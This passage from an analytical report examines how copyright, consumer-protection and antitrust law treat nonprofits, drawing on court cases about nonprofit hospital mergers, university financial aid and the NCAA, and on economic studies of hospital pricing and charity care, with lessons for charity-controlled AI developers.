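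The nonprofit's exception doesn't transfer to the company, however. LAION's dataset contains only links, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them again and needs its own legal basis. It benefits from LAION's work in sorting billions of images but doesn't gain LAION's right to copy those whose owners have opted out. Laundering could work better if the nonprofit supplied a trained model, but a Munich court held in November 2025 that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were unlawful copies (Mondaq, *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*). The general exception covered the preparation of training data but not copies that remained in the model, according to the Bavarian state's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). OpenAI has appealed.

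Both points could change. Germany's highest civil court heard Kneschke's appeal in September 2026 and was considering whether to ask the EU's top court for guidance, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The German court's decision is due on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). In a case against Google, an adviser to the EU's top court has argued that the general exception usually covers AI training, provided that developers have lawful access to the material and don't take it from pirate sites, according to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). The EU court often follows such advice but doesn't have to. If it follows this advice, companies will have less reason to seek a nonprofit's help, except for works whose owners have opted out.

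### What a charity with an AI company could use

The table applies each rule to a charity that controls a commercial AI developer.

| Rule | Status | Protects the charity? | Protects the company? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC Act's limit | In force | Probably | No |
| Nonprofit Institutions Act | In force | Only for goods it buys for its own use | No |
| Gift annuity acts | In force | Only for certain planned gifts | No |
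| Charitable immunity | Mostly abolished | Not in California; limited in a few states | No |
| Labour law exclusion for hospitals | Ended in 1974 | No | No |
| California privacy exemption | In force | Yes, with an exception for some affiliates | No |
| New York's university exemption | From January 2027 | No | No |
| EU AI Act's research exclusion | In force | Yes, for research | Yes, for research |
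| California's SB 53 | No exemption for nonprofits | No | No |
| German research exception | In force; LAION appeal pending | If it does noncommercial research | No |

The limit on the FTC's authority over charities matters most for public promises. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation falsely announced that the company's test environments were secure. To sue the Foundation, the FTC would have to show that the Foundation operates for its own or its members' profit. The Foundation's stake in the company could earn it billions, but on Matthes's reading that isn't profit if the money goes to its charitable purpose. Investors would also gain from the false assurance, but they are shareholders of the company, not members of the charity. The Grand Canyon ruling suggests that their gain wouldn't count, though a different court could disagree. If the company made the same announcement, the FTC could sue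 it like any other business. The FTC sent demands to AI companies in 2026. California could sue either the Foundation or the company.

A charity can also lose an exemption by controlling a company. California's privacy act covers a charity that controls a business, shares its branding and receives its customers' personal information. The OpenAI Foundation shares a name with its company, so it would probably be subject to the act if the company gave it users' chat records. Similarly, under New York's revenue test, a charity with revenue of $10 million that trained a very large model would escape the strictest duties on its own, but not if it controlled a company with revenue of $5 billion.

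A company could try to use its charity's exemptions by moving work into the charity. Copyright law leaves the most room for this, because the charity could analyse works whose owners had opted out. But German law lets a research organisation share its copies only with a defined group for joint research or with people checking the quality of the research, so the charity couldn't just hand them to the company. The charity would lose the exception if the company's executives effectively ran it and got its results first. Moving a dangerous experiment into the charity would achieve even less, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act would apply to the charity as they do to the company. The attorney general who supervises the charity would also have clearer authority to ask why it ran the experiment.

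## How courts treated nonprofit hospitals and universities in antitrust cases

Nonprofits have no exemption from the Sherman Act or from the Clayton Act's rules on mergers, so any special treatment under those laws has to come from judges. Hospital mergers are the best place to look for it because most of the hospitals in the contested cases were nonprofits, and their lawyers regularly argued that a charity would not abuse a monopoly. One judge accepted that argument after finding that the merger would create market power. Several others sympathised with it, but appeals courts mostly did not.

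### How a merger case works

The Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The government usually asks a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, which stops the deal while the FTC holds its own, slower trial. Hospitals often abandon a merger if they lose at this stage.

The government must first define a market, meaning a set of services and the area where patients could realistically go for them. It then measures concentration, usually with an index calculated by squaring each competitor's percentage share and adding the squares. If four hospitals have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a town's patients, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000. A merger of the hospitals with 40% and 20% raises it to 4,600. Under the guidelines that federal agencies used in the 1990s, a market with an index above 1,800 was highly concentrated, and a merger that raised the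 index there by more than 100 points was likely to create or strengthen market power.

A judge who accepts the government's figures presumes that the merger is illegal. The hospitals can then try to show that the figures mislead, for example because a new rival could easily open. If they succeed, the government has to produce more evidence of harm. Nonprofit status normally matters only at this rebuttal stage. Hospitals that persuade the judge to define the market much more broadly may not need a rebuttal, because their combined share of that market looks harmless.

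### Rockford and Augusta

In 1989 the Justice Department won an injunction against a merger of the two largest hospitals in Rockford, Illinois, a city of 140,000 people. Both were nonprofits, and together they had 64% to 72% of the market. On appeal they argued that nonprofits don't try to maximise profits and so have no reason to avoid competing. Posner (1990), the judge who later co-wrote the model of the altruistic monopolist, upheld the injunction in *United States of America v. Rockford Memorial Corporation*. "The ideology of nonprofit enterprise is cooperative rather than competitive", he wrote, so managers who care less about profit may be less inclined to fix prices but also less inclined to undercut a rival.

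Posner left the question open in principle. He said the hospitals had offered only argument, and he wanted statistical studies of whether hospital prices are higher where there are fewer hospitals.

The Rockford hospitals argued that the relevant part of the Clayton Act covers only bodies under the FTC's jurisdiction, which excludes charities. Posner thought they were wrong, but the government had failed to make the right counterargument, so he decided the case under the Sherman Act instead. A year later, in a case from Augusta, Georgia, an appeals court held that the Clayton Act does cover nonprofit hospitals.

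In Augusta, University Hospital wanted to buy St. Joseph, a Catholic hospital. The purchase would have left four competitors and given University about 43% of the market. The trial judge refused an injunction and called University's board "quite simply above collusion". The judge also objected to "wasteful competition" between the two hospitals, and worried that blocking the sale would force an order of nuns to continue a mission they no longer wanted.

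Tjoflat (1991) reversed that decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. University Health, Inc*. He reasoned that University's board was free to set its own prices, so its record of public service was a poor guide to the future. Nonprofit status would not "by itself" overcome the presumption of illegality, but a nonprofit could still win if it added evidence about how nonprofits actually set prices.

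### Butterworth, the case the nonprofits won

Butterworth and Blodgett, the two largest of the four general hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan, presented such evidence to defend the merger they agreed to in 1995. Blodgett had outgrown its site and planned a $187 million replacement, but a citizens' commission concluded that the area already had enough room for inpatients. The FTC asked for an injunction to block the merger, and McKeague (1996), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Butterworth Health Corp*, accepted the agency's account of the market.

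The merged hospital would have had 47% to 65% of general inpatient care in the area, depending on whether share was measured by beds, discharges or revenue. Its share of basic services such as childbirth would have been 65% to 70%. The concentration index would have risen by at least 1,064 points, to between 2,767 and 4,521. State law made a new hospital unlikely, and McKeague doubted that the two smaller hospitals could defeat a price rise. So the presumption of illegality applied, and the merging hospitals had to rebut it.

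The hospitals' economist, William Lynk, had compared hospitals across California and found that nonprofits with larger market shares charged less. He reported the same pattern in Michigan. The FTC's economist, Keith Leffler, got similar results on prices from the Michigan data, but he also found higher profit margins in concentrated markets. He suggested that many of those markets were rural, where hospitals cost less to run. If he was right, Lynk's correlation was weak evidence about the effects of mergers. Low rural costs could produce it even if every merger raised prices, because merging two city hospitals wouldn't give them rural costs. McKeague acknowledged that the experts disagreed about causes but still counted the correlation in the hospitals' favour. Most later studies disputed Lynk's findings.

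McKeague also trusted business leaders like the hospitals' chairmen to hold prices down, because their own employees used the hospitals. Blodgett's chairman ran a large bank, and Butterworth's had co-founded Amway, the area's largest employer. McKeague quoted an earlier ruling that compared a community-run hospital to a consumer cooperative, whose owners would only be overcharging themselves. The FTC replied that board members soon become loyal to the hospital, and pointed to both hospitals' above-average profit margins. McKeague saw "responsible stewardship" in those margins, because the hospitals had earned them while charging below-average prices. An AI developer could not easily use the cooperative argument, since its customers are spread around the world and have no seats on its charity's board.

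The hospitals also made five pledges, which they called their Community Commitment.

| Subject | Pledge | FTC's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List prices | Frozen for three years, then no rise above inflation for four | Temporary, and price rises were already slowing |
| Prices to managed-care plans (insurers that bargain for discounts) | Frozen on the same timetable, at equal rates for the largest plans | Would end the competition that had won the discounts |
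| Profit margin | A permanent target, then 7% to 8%, based on the more profitable health systems nationally | Far above the industry average |
| Care for the poor | A $6 million annual fund for clinics, immunisation and similar programmes, triple the existing amount | None specific |
| Governance | New board members from the community, and a public meeting on prices each year | None specific |

The hospitals valued the price pledges at $207 million over seven years, assuming that prices would otherwise keep rising at their historical rates of about 6.2% a year for patients paying list prices and 3% for managed-care plans. If increases were slowing, as the FTC said, the pledges were worth less.

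Most of the opposition came from managed-care plans. McKeague thought their discounts only shifted costs to other patients, and wrote that hospitals were in the business of "saving lives" and the plans in the business of "saving dollars". He expected the merger to save more than $100 million, mostly by avoiding duplicate construction. Courts normally require merging hospitals to prove that savings will reach consumers, but McKeague concluded that these would "invariably be passed on to consumers" because the hospitals were nonprofits and had made the pledges.

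Judge McKeague refused the injunction in September 1996, on condition that the hospitals signed a decree binding them to their pledges. An appeals court affirmed his decision in an unpublished ruling, and the FTC dropped its own case after the hospitals announced in September 1997 that they would merge immediately. McKeague's order had expressly kept his authority over the pledges only while appeals or FTC proceedings continued, so once both had ended, it was unclear who could enforce a profit limit meant to be permanent. Some states have approved mergers on similar promises, which state officials then supervise.

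### Were the judges sympathetic, or the markets badly drawn?

Richman (2007), in *Antitrust and Nonprofit Hospital Mergers*, counted seven government defeats in a row since 1994 and argued that courts were protecting nonprofits from normal antitrust scrutiny. Some judges' statements support his argument. A Virginia judge allowed a merger in 1989 partly on the expectation that business leaders on the hospitals' boards would demand lower charges. In a Missouri case, a judge told the FTC that officials in Washington "ought to stay in D.C." Peter Hammer and William Sage, whom Richman cites, suspected that judges felt a social affinity with hospital trustees because both come from much the same elite.

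Richman mainly objected that the courts had asked whether nonprofit hospitals with market power charge less than for-profit hospitals with market power, when the legal question is whether a merger raises prices at all. In Philipson and Posner's model, for example, altruistic hospitals that merged charged less than an ordinary monopolist but more than they had before merging.

Richman added that insurance makes hospital monopolies unusually costly. In the earlier example, where care costs 40 to provide and patients buy 100 − P units, an ordinary monopolist charges 70. If insurers pay half of every bill, patients face only half the price and buy 100 − P/2 units, so the monopolist's most profitable price rises to 120. Competing hospitals would still charge 40. He also doubted that employers on a hospital's board guard against high prices, since economists generally find that workers bear the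 cost of their own health insurance through lower wages.

These are good reasons to think that McKeague decided Butterworth wrongly. They don't show that sympathy for nonprofits explains all seven of the government's defeats, because the cases were quite different from one another. The FTC's own commissioners decided one of them. Another, in 1999, concerned Tenet, an investor-owned chain that wanted to buy its main rival in Poplar Bluff, Missouri, so sympathy for a charity couldn't explain the result. In Dubuque, Iowa, the government lost even though the judge called the nonprofit defence a "questionable legal proposition".

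Geography explains more of the defeats. Courts relied on a test that traced where patients came from and where local residents went for treatment. If many residents travelled to a distant city, the test added that city's hospitals to the market, and the merging hospitals' share shrank. Capps, Dranove and Zabinski (2017) explain that the test misled judges by assuming that because some patients travel, many others would do so if prices rose. But insured patients hardly notice a price rise, and many want treatment near home. Insurers that sell plans to these patients have to include a local hospital, which can therefore charge more. The test didn't always favour hospitals, and in Butterworth it supported the FTC's proposed market.

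Richman considered this explanation in congressional testimony, *The Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act, Consolidation*. He said that most of the rulings ostensibly rested on findings of fact, but that these were often so arbitrary that they signalled scepticism about applying antitrust law to hospitals. He may be right, though it is hard to tell whether a poor finding reflects bias or error. The Tenet ruling suggests that some of the scepticism extended to all hospitals, not just nonprofits.

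### The later hospital rulings

The FTC recovered with a 2004 challenge to a merger completed four years earlier, in which Evanston Northwestern Healthcare, a nonprofit group near Chicago, bought Highland Park Hospital. Because the merger was complete, the agency didn't need a federal judge's injunction and could examine the prices the hospitals had actually charged. It found that they had substantially raised prices to managed-care plans. In *Concurring Opinion of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch*, Rosch (2007) agreed that the purchase was illegal but thought the other commissioners had made the case harder than necessary. The FTC left the hospitals merged and ordered them to negotiate with insurers separately.

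Courts then began to side with the agency. In *Federal Trade Commission v. OSF Healthcare System*, Kapala (2012) blocked another merger between nonprofits in Rockford, again involving Rockford Memorial.

The ProMedica case was a closer test of whether Butterworth still carried weight, because it reached the same appeals court. ProMedica, a nonprofit with three hospitals around Toledo, Ohio, had bought St. Luke's, an independent nonprofit. The FTC (2012) put ProMedica's share after the purchase at nearly 60% of general inpatient care and over 80% of obstetrics. Kethledge (2014) upheld the agency's order for a unanimous panel in *ProMedica Health Sys., Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *ProMedica v. FTC*, ProMedica didn't claim that the merger would benefit consumers, and St. Luke's own chief executive had said that it could "harm the community by forcing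 higher rates on them". The hospitals in Butterworth had made a far better case, so the different results don't prove that the court had changed its mind about nonprofits.

In 2016 a trial judge allowed the two largest hospital systems around Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, to merge. Like McKeague, he was reassured by promises about price, in this case contracts that protected two large insurers for at least five years. The appeals court unanimously reversed him (Fisher 2016). Arnold & Porter's *Third Circuit Reverses Penn State Hershey Decision in Major Win for FTC* (2016) identifies the geographic market as the most important issue. The court refused to use private price contracts to determine the size of that market. The hospitals abandoned the merger.

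Much the same happened in Chicago to Advocate and NorthShore (formerly Evanston Northwestern). They won at trial, lost on appeal, and abandoned the merger after the trial judge blocked it, according to Robinson Bradshaw's *Federal District Court Blocks Merger Between Two Chicago Health Systems*. But the government lost in December 2020, when a Philadelphia judge allowed two nonprofit systems, Jefferson and Einstein, to merge because he rejected the FTC's market definition.

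Market definition largely explains both the government's defeats and its later recovery. The nonprofit argument clearly made a difference in Butterworth. It also swayed the trial judge in the Augusta case, but not the appeals court.

Neither run of results is a good measure of leniency toward nonprofits, because the government chooses which mergers to challenge. If judges blocked ordinary hospital mergers above a 40% market share but nonprofit ones only above 60%, an agency that knew this would sue only above those lines and could win equally often against both kinds of hospital. The leniency would show up in unchallenged nonprofit mergers with shares between 40% and 60%. The losing streak suggests that the agencies misjudged what judges would accept, which could happen whether the judges favoured nonprofits or used a poor test.

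### Universities and financial aid

The clearest example of courts reasoning more gently about nonprofits is a case about universities. From 1958 the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) met each spring to compare the financial aid they planned to offer students admitted to more than one of them. If one university thought a family could pay $8,000 and another thought $10,000, they settled on a common figure, so the family couldn't use one offer to bargain for a better one. They also agreed not to give merit scholarships. Companies that agreed on what each shared customer would pay would normally be guilty of price-fixing, and courts would not consider their reasons for doing it.

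The Justice Department sued the Ivy League universities and MIT in 1991 over their agreement on financial aid. The Ivy League universities settled, and MIT lost at trial. MIT argued that bidding for the best students would use up money that poorer students needed. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the appeals court rejected MIT's claim that financial aid was charity and so outside the Sherman Act, since aid is a discount on the price of a service. But it also held that the trial judge had condemned the agreement too quickly, and had to weigh whether it widened access to elite universities and whether the universities could achieve that with less harm to competition.

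The court gave MIT a fuller hearing than price-fixers usually get, partly because of MIT's public purpose and partly because of earlier cases about professional associations. It did not exempt MIT from antitrust law. The government and MIT settled before a second trial.

Congress then gave universities more protection than the court had. A 1994 law, which followed a temporary one from 1992, let universities agree to award aid only on the basis of need and to use common principles for assessing need. They still couldn't agree on an individual student's award. The exemption covered only universities that admitted students without regard to their ability to pay. Congress renewed it several times but let it expire on September 30, 2022.

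By then former students had sued. Their class action, filed in January 2022 and eventually covering 17 universities, alleges that some of the universities favoured the children of wealthy donors, so the group never met the condition for the exemption. The judge refused to dismiss the case that August. The students estimated the overcharge at $685 million, which antitrust law would triple if they won. Twelve universities, including Yale, Columbia and Duke, agreed to pay about $320 million in total without admitting wrongdoing. Cornell, Georgetown, Notre Dame, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT were still fighting the case in 2025.

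### College sport, from deference to ordinary treatment

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), a nonprofit whose members are mostly universities, writes the rules of American college sport. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down the NCAA's limits on how many football games each university could televise. The Court confirmed that antitrust law covers nonprofits, which is why both Posner and Tjoflat cited the case against hospitals. But the Court also remarked that college sport depended on amateurism and that the NCAA needed room to preserve it. For decades lower courts treated that remark as a reason to uphold limits on paying athletes. They were deferring to amateurism more than to nonprofit status, which had not protected the television rules.

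In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the NCAA's limits on education-related benefits for athletes, such as money for graduate school. The NCAA had asked for lenient review, partly because it pursued important social aims as well as commercial ones. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Court's 1984 remark supporting amateurism rules was not binding, and that the NCAA should take any request for special treatment to Congress. He also noted that the association's president earned nearly $4 million a year. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the NCAA "is not above the law". In 2025, a court approved a settlement that lets universities pay athletes directly.

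AI developers could face the same issue if two of them agreed to delay a powerful model for safety reasons. They could cite the Brown ruling to argue that a judge should weigh the public benefit. But Gorsuch relied on a 1978 case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts would probably treat a charity that controls an AI company the same way unless Congress passed an exemption, as it did for the universities.

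## What studies found about nonprofit hospitals' prices and charity care

When McKeague allowed the Butterworth merger, he predicted that a nonprofit hospital with few competitors would not overcharge its patients. Economists have tested that prediction on other hospitals. Their results help show how much harm a judge's leniency toward nonprofits could do, though not whether nonprofits faced less scrutiny. Leniency does little harm if nonprofits keep prices down even with few competitors, but patients and employers pay more if nonprofits raise prices as for-profit hospitals would.

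Capps and colleagues separate two reasons for treating nonprofit mergers leniently. The first, which McKeague believed, is that nonprofits won't use their market power. The second is that they will use it to raise prices, but will spend the proceeds on people who can't pay. The second reason therefore depends on evidence about charity care.

### Do nonprofits hold prices down?

The main evidence that nonprofit hospitals charge less than for-profits when they have market power is a California comparison, which the hospitals' economist relied on in the Butterworth merger case. *Nonprofit Hospital Mergers and the Exercise of Market Power* (Lynk, 1995) reported that for-profit hospitals with larger market shares charged significantly more than nonprofits with similar shares, and found no systematic tendency for nonprofits' prices to rise with market share.

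Dranove and Ludwick (1999), in *Competition and Pricing by Nonprofit Hospitals*, corrected Lynk's analysis of his 1989 data and could not support that conclusion, though they did not prove the opposite. Lynk had treated a hospital's market share as a cause of its prices, but it may also be a result of them. If one of two hospitals with equal shares cuts its prices and insurers send it more patients, a study a year later will find a large hospital with low prices. That pattern doesn't show how a merger would affect prices. Dranove and Ludwick also objected that prices per admission are hard to compare because admissions differ.

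Simpson and Shin's *Do Nonprofit Hospitals Exercise Market Power?* (1998) found the opposite in the same state four years later. In 1993, California nonprofits charged more in concentrated markets. The working paper that the FTC published used two measures of market power, concentration within the county and distance to the nearest competitor, and both gave the same result. Distance is the more convincing measure, because a hospital can't change how far it is from a competitor by cutting prices. Isolated hospitals may differ in other ways, but if they are cheaper to run, as the FTC's economist suggested in Butterworth, that would make the effect of market power on prices look smaller. The study covers a single year, so it compares different hospitals and doesn't follow any hospital as it gains market power.

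Researchers were able to do that after a hospital purchase in Santa Cruz, California. In March 1990 Dominican, a Catholic nonprofit hospital, bought the only other hospital in the city from a for-profit chain. The deal was too small to require advance notice to the government, and within five months Dominican had turned the building into a nursing and rehabilitation centre. That left one competitor in the county, Watsonville Community, a locally run nonprofit 14 miles away. McKeague's consumer-cooperative argument fits this kind of hospital best.

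Vita and Sacher (2001), in *The Competitive Effects of Not-for-Profit Hospital Mergers*, tracked both hospitals quarterly from 1986 to 1996. They measured price as the average amount received per privately insured admission, after discounts, and compared it with the average at 16 similar California hospitals in counties without mergers. They adjusted for how ill patients were, how long they stayed and what local staff earned. After the merger, price per admission rose relative to the comparison group by about $1,005 at Dominican (roughly 23% of its average price over the whole period) and about $672 at Watsonville (roughly 17%).

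Vita and Sacher looked for signs of better care that might have justified the higher prices. Spending per admission rose by $173 at Dominican and $79 at Watsonville, but neither increase was distinguishable from zero. Better local care should also have led more county residents to choose it over hospitals elsewhere, but the proportion who did so stayed the same or fell slightly.

The price estimates are not very precise. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as Dominican's about 6 times in 100, and one as large as Watsonville's about 10 times in 100, while researchers usually want fewer than 5. An earthquake hit the area in October 1989, months before the merger, and may have affected Watsonville's prices, although the hospital treated no fewer patients afterwards. The study is good evidence that nonprofits can raise prices when a competitor disappears, but it doesn't compare this merger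 with a for-profit one, so it can't show whether a for-profit owner would have raised them more.

Capps and colleagues cite four more case studies of nonprofit mergers, all of which found price increases. In one, two insurers paid more after the merger, a third paid less and a fourth paid about the same. Economists tend to study mergers that already look suspicious, so these cases probably overstate how much a typical merger raises prices.

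Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum (2023), in *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement*, avoided that problem by studying 558 mergers between 2009 and 2016. They used records of about 8 million admissions of privately insured patients and focused on 401 hospitals that merged only once. Prices at those hospitals rose about 5% relative to other hospitals, with estimates from 4% to 9% depending on the comparison group. The increases built up over four or five years, probably because insurers renegotiate their contracts only every few years.

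About 73% of the 401 hospitals were nonprofits, 20% were for-profits, and most of the rest were public. The 5% price increase is an average across all of them, so it doesn't directly measure what nonprofits did. But if only the for-profits had raised prices, they would have needed increases of about 25% to produce that average. Most estimates of how much hospital mergers raise prices are much smaller, so some of the rise very likely came from nonprofits.

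Merger studies can also mislead because officials block some of the worst deals before they happen, though they block few. *Is There Too Little Antitrust Enforcement in the US Hospital Sector?* (Brot, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FTC acted against 13 of the more than 1,000 hospital mergers between 2002 and 2020. The agency's own screening tools would have flagged about a fifth of the mergers as likely to lessen competition, and the flagged mergers from 2010 to 2015 raised prices by more than 5%. Enforcement was weak across the whole sector, including for-profit chains, and small budgets and court defeats in the 1990s could explain this without any special leniency toward charities.

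Burke and Chang's *System-Affiliated Hospitals Associated with Higher Prices* (2025) used private insurance claims from 2012 to 2021. Nonprofits charged more than for-profits for inpatient care throughout, and their inpatient prices grew by 45%, against 35% at for-profits. For-profits charged more for outpatient care. The Health Care Cost Institute's *Outpatient Hospital Prices Are Higher among System-Affiliated, For-Profit, and Urban Hospitals* puts the average outpatient price between 2012 and 2022 at $404 for for-profits and $378 for nonprofits, a gap of about 7%. Campaigners for lower prices tend to quote the inpatient findings. For example, Arnold Ventures' *Commercial Sector Prices* (2026) states that nonprofits charged more and raised prices faster.

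Neither half is strong evidence about market power, because nonprofit hospitals are often larger, and larger hospitals may take more complicated cases. Burke and Chang concluded that ownership may not be a meaningful guide to price growth.

### Does monopoly profit pay for care of the poor?

Capps and colleagues modelled the cross-subsidy argument, in which a merged hospital charges insured patients more and uses the profit to treat poor patients below cost. But managers aren't obliged to spend the profit that way. They could spend it on higher salaries or new equipment to attract insured patients, or lose it through inefficiency.

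Other researchers have found that hospitals use profitable services to support unprofitable ones. This matters for antitrust if nonprofits do it more than for-profits when competition weakens. Capps and colleagues tested whether they do, using about 3,500 yearly observations of nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals in California from 2001 to 2011.

The dollar value of free care that hospitals report is a poor measure of charity care, because it is often based on list prices that almost nobody pays. If two hospitals each treat an uninsured patient at a cost of $10,000, but one has a list price of $30,000 and the other $50,000, the second appears far more generous. Hospitals also differ in whether they record an unpaid bill as charity care, which they agreed to provide free, or as bad debt, which they had hoped to collect.

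Capps and colleagues therefore used three measures, starting with reported charity care. The second added bad debt, which removed the classification problem but not the list-price problem. The third, which they preferred, was the volume of inpatient care given to uninsured patients, weighted by the typical cost of each type of treatment. Between 2001 and 2011, charity care and bad debt each more than tripled in dollars across the state, while the weighted volume of uninsured inpatient care grew by only about half.

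To measure competition, they calculated the concentration index for each combination of postcode and type of illness, then averaged the results for each hospital, weighted by where its patients came from. This avoided drawing a boundary around the market, which had caused much trouble in court.

In comparisons across hospitals, less competition went with more inpatient care for the uninsured at nonprofits and for-profits, but less at government hospitals. A 10% higher index, meaning less competition, went with about 6% more of this care at both nonprofits and for-profits. On the measure that includes bad debt, the increase was about 1.5% at nonprofits and 4% at for-profits. If market power leads hospitals to give more of this care, the effect was at least as large at for-profits as at nonprofits.

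A stricter test follows each hospital over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences such as location. With this test, the researchers found no reliable link between concentration and any of the three measures, and nonprofits responded no more than for-profits did. But when a hospital's concentration index rose by 10%, its prices for insured patients rose by roughly 4%, again with little difference between nonprofits and for-profits. The nonprofits were raising the money that the cross-subsidy argument requires, but there was no clear sign that uninsured patients benefited.

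Travel times are consistent with this. At the quarter of hospitals where market concentration increased most, privately insured patients' average travel time rose from 20.5 minutes in 2001 to 24 minutes in 2007, while uninsured patients' average was 23.5 minutes in both years. Hospitals that gained market power seem to have drawn privately insured patients from further away while accepting much the same group of uninsured patients.

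The study covers one state and ends in 2011, before the main expansion of public insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Its preferred measure leaves out outpatient clinics, which were treating a growing share of patients. The estimates that follow hospitals over time are also imprecise. For nonprofits, a 10% rise in the index could go with anything from a 1% fall in care for the uninsured to a 7% rise. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit, though an earlier study of Texas and Florida, cited by Capps and colleagues, also found none. If anything, hospitals there gave more charity care where competition was stronger.

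### What nonprofits do provide

Nonprofit hospitals might be more generous than for-profit ones to begin with, even if they don't become more generous as they gain market power. The table gives Capps and colleagues' figures for California over the same period.

| | Nonprofit | For-profit | Government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of beds | 218 | 133 | 152 |
| Share of all beds | 65% | 18% | 16% |
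| Share of charity care and bad debt, in dollars | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| Share of inpatient care for the uninsured, by volume | 55% | 11% | 34% |
| Has an emergency department | 84.5% | 73.5% | 88.5% |
| Has a trauma service | 16.7% | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| Offers childbirth services | 71.5% | 57.3% | 59.1% |
| Offers psychiatric care | 25.0% | 25.8% | 29.2% |
| Has a burn intensive care unit | 3.5% | 1.8% | 4.7% |

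The services in the lower half of the table often lose money, and nonprofits were more likely than for-profits to offer each of them except psychiatric care. A town with a nonprofit hospital was more likely to have somewhere to take a badly injured patient. Some of the gap may come from size, since a larger hospital can more easily support a trauma team. When competition weakened, nonprofits were no more likely than for-profits to add these services, so the evidence supports having nonprofit hospitals but not letting them merge.

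Nonprofits also gave the uninsured about a third more inpatient care per bed than for-profits did. The gap was no longer statistically significant after Capps and colleagues controlled for size, competition, teaching status and the local population. Government hospitals had 16% of the beds and provided 34% of this care.

Other evidence favours nonprofits, though most of it can be read in more than one way. A 2001 study cited by Capps and colleagues found that for-profit hospitals cost Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, more than nonprofits did for care of similar quality. Medicare sets its own prices, so the for-profits were probably ordering more expensive procedures. *The Corporatization of Independent Hospitals* (Andreyeva, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 100 independent hospitals after larger hospital groups bought them. According to NBER's summary,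 *Economic Impact of Hospital Acquisitions*, annual operating costs fell by $94,000 more per bed when the buyer was for-profit. Nonprofit buyers may have protected staff and services, or they may have missed savings that patients would never have noticed.

A thesis by Mariluz on hospital mergers from 2016 to 2021 found that merged nonprofits treated more patients covered by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, while merged for-profits treated more uninsured and charity patients. Both changes help poorer people, so the findings don't clearly favour either kind of owner.

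Hospitals also argue that mergers improve care. Their national association, AHA (2019), reported that mergers reduced deaths and readmissions, and concluded that they "aren't about market power". The association represents the hospitals that want to merge, and its claim is about mergers in general, not nonprofit ones specifically. Mark Pauly and Lawton Burns, who study hospital consolidation, disagree with its conclusion in Penn LDI's *From Secret Health Care Prices to Too Much Information*. They advise officials to treat nonprofit and for-profit mergers alike because they see no evidence that the form of ownership matters. They also concede that nobody has found a robust set of quality measures, which weakens confident claims on either side.

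### What the tax exemption buys

US nonprofit hospitals pay no federal income tax and usually no state property tax, and in return they are supposed to provide community benefit. Whaley (2025), an expert on health care markets, told a congressional committee that the tax benefits are worth more than $37 billion a year and exceed community benefit by more than $25 billion. That would put community benefit at roughly $12 billion a year.

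The size of that shortfall depends on which benefits are counted. A 2015 study cited by Capps and colleagues found that charity care made up about 25% of nonprofits' reported community benefit. Another 45% was unreimbursed costs of treating patients on Medicaid and similar programmes, 15% was subsidised health services, and the rest included teaching and research. Suppose a hospital with that mix reports $100 million of community benefit and has an exemption worth $30 million. Its charity care alone is worth $5 million less than the exemption, but its total community benefit is worth more than three times as much as the exemption.

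Hospitals have a reasonable case for the wider count, because a hospital that treats a Medicaid patient for less than the treatment costs loses money and the public benefits. But for-profit hospitals take such patients too, and they pay tax. It is much harder to defend counting the difference between list prices and what private insurers actually paid, which the IRS found in 2009 that about a fifth of hospitals did. A hospital could raise the list price of an operation from $10,000 to $15,000, accept the same $6,000 from the insurer, and report another $5,000 of community benefit.

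A fairer test of the tax exemption is how much more a nonprofit gives than a for-profit would. Capps and colleagues cite figures that the Congressional Budget Office published in 2006. Charity care and bad debt came to $4.70 of every $100 of operating expenses at nonprofits, $4.20 at for-profits and $13 at government hospitals. A nonprofit with expenses of $500 million therefore provided $23.5 million of unpaid care, and a for-profit of the same size provided $21 million. In return for its exemption, the nonprofit provided $2.5 million of additional care, plus whatever it did in teaching, research or unprofitable services. The figures are old, and they include bills the hospitals tried to collect. Even so, a large total is weak evidence for the exemption if taxpaying hospitals provide nearly as much.

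### What carries over to AI developers

Economists could study hospitals this closely because California collects their accounts and patient records, and hundreds of hospitals operate under different kinds of owner. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, but someone could still study their prices in much the same way, for instance by checking whether a charity-controlled developer charged more after a competitor left the market. Safety work has no standard unit like the weighted admission, so nobody can yet say whether a hybrid does more of it than an ordinary company of the same size.

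An AI developer could overstate its safety spending much as a hospital can overstate charity care by valuing it at list prices, because the developer has at least as much freedom in its accounting. It could count the cost of training a model to follow instructions, which makes the model safer but also easier to sell. It could also value its computing at market rates when it paid much less. Regulators would learn more from counting the work, such as how many outside testers examined a model before release and for how long, though they still wouldn't know how good the testing was.

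AI developers can make a similar cross-subsidy argument, that they have to be large and profitable to pay for safety research. The hospital results are a reason to ask for evidence before accepting this as grounds for leniency. If a developer's revenue grew from $10 billion to $50 billion while its safety staff doubled, its safety staff would have fallen by 60% relative to revenue. The useful comparison would be with an ordinary company growing at the same rate. A hybrid also has less reason than a hospital to pass on its gains, since investors have a claim to part of the profit.

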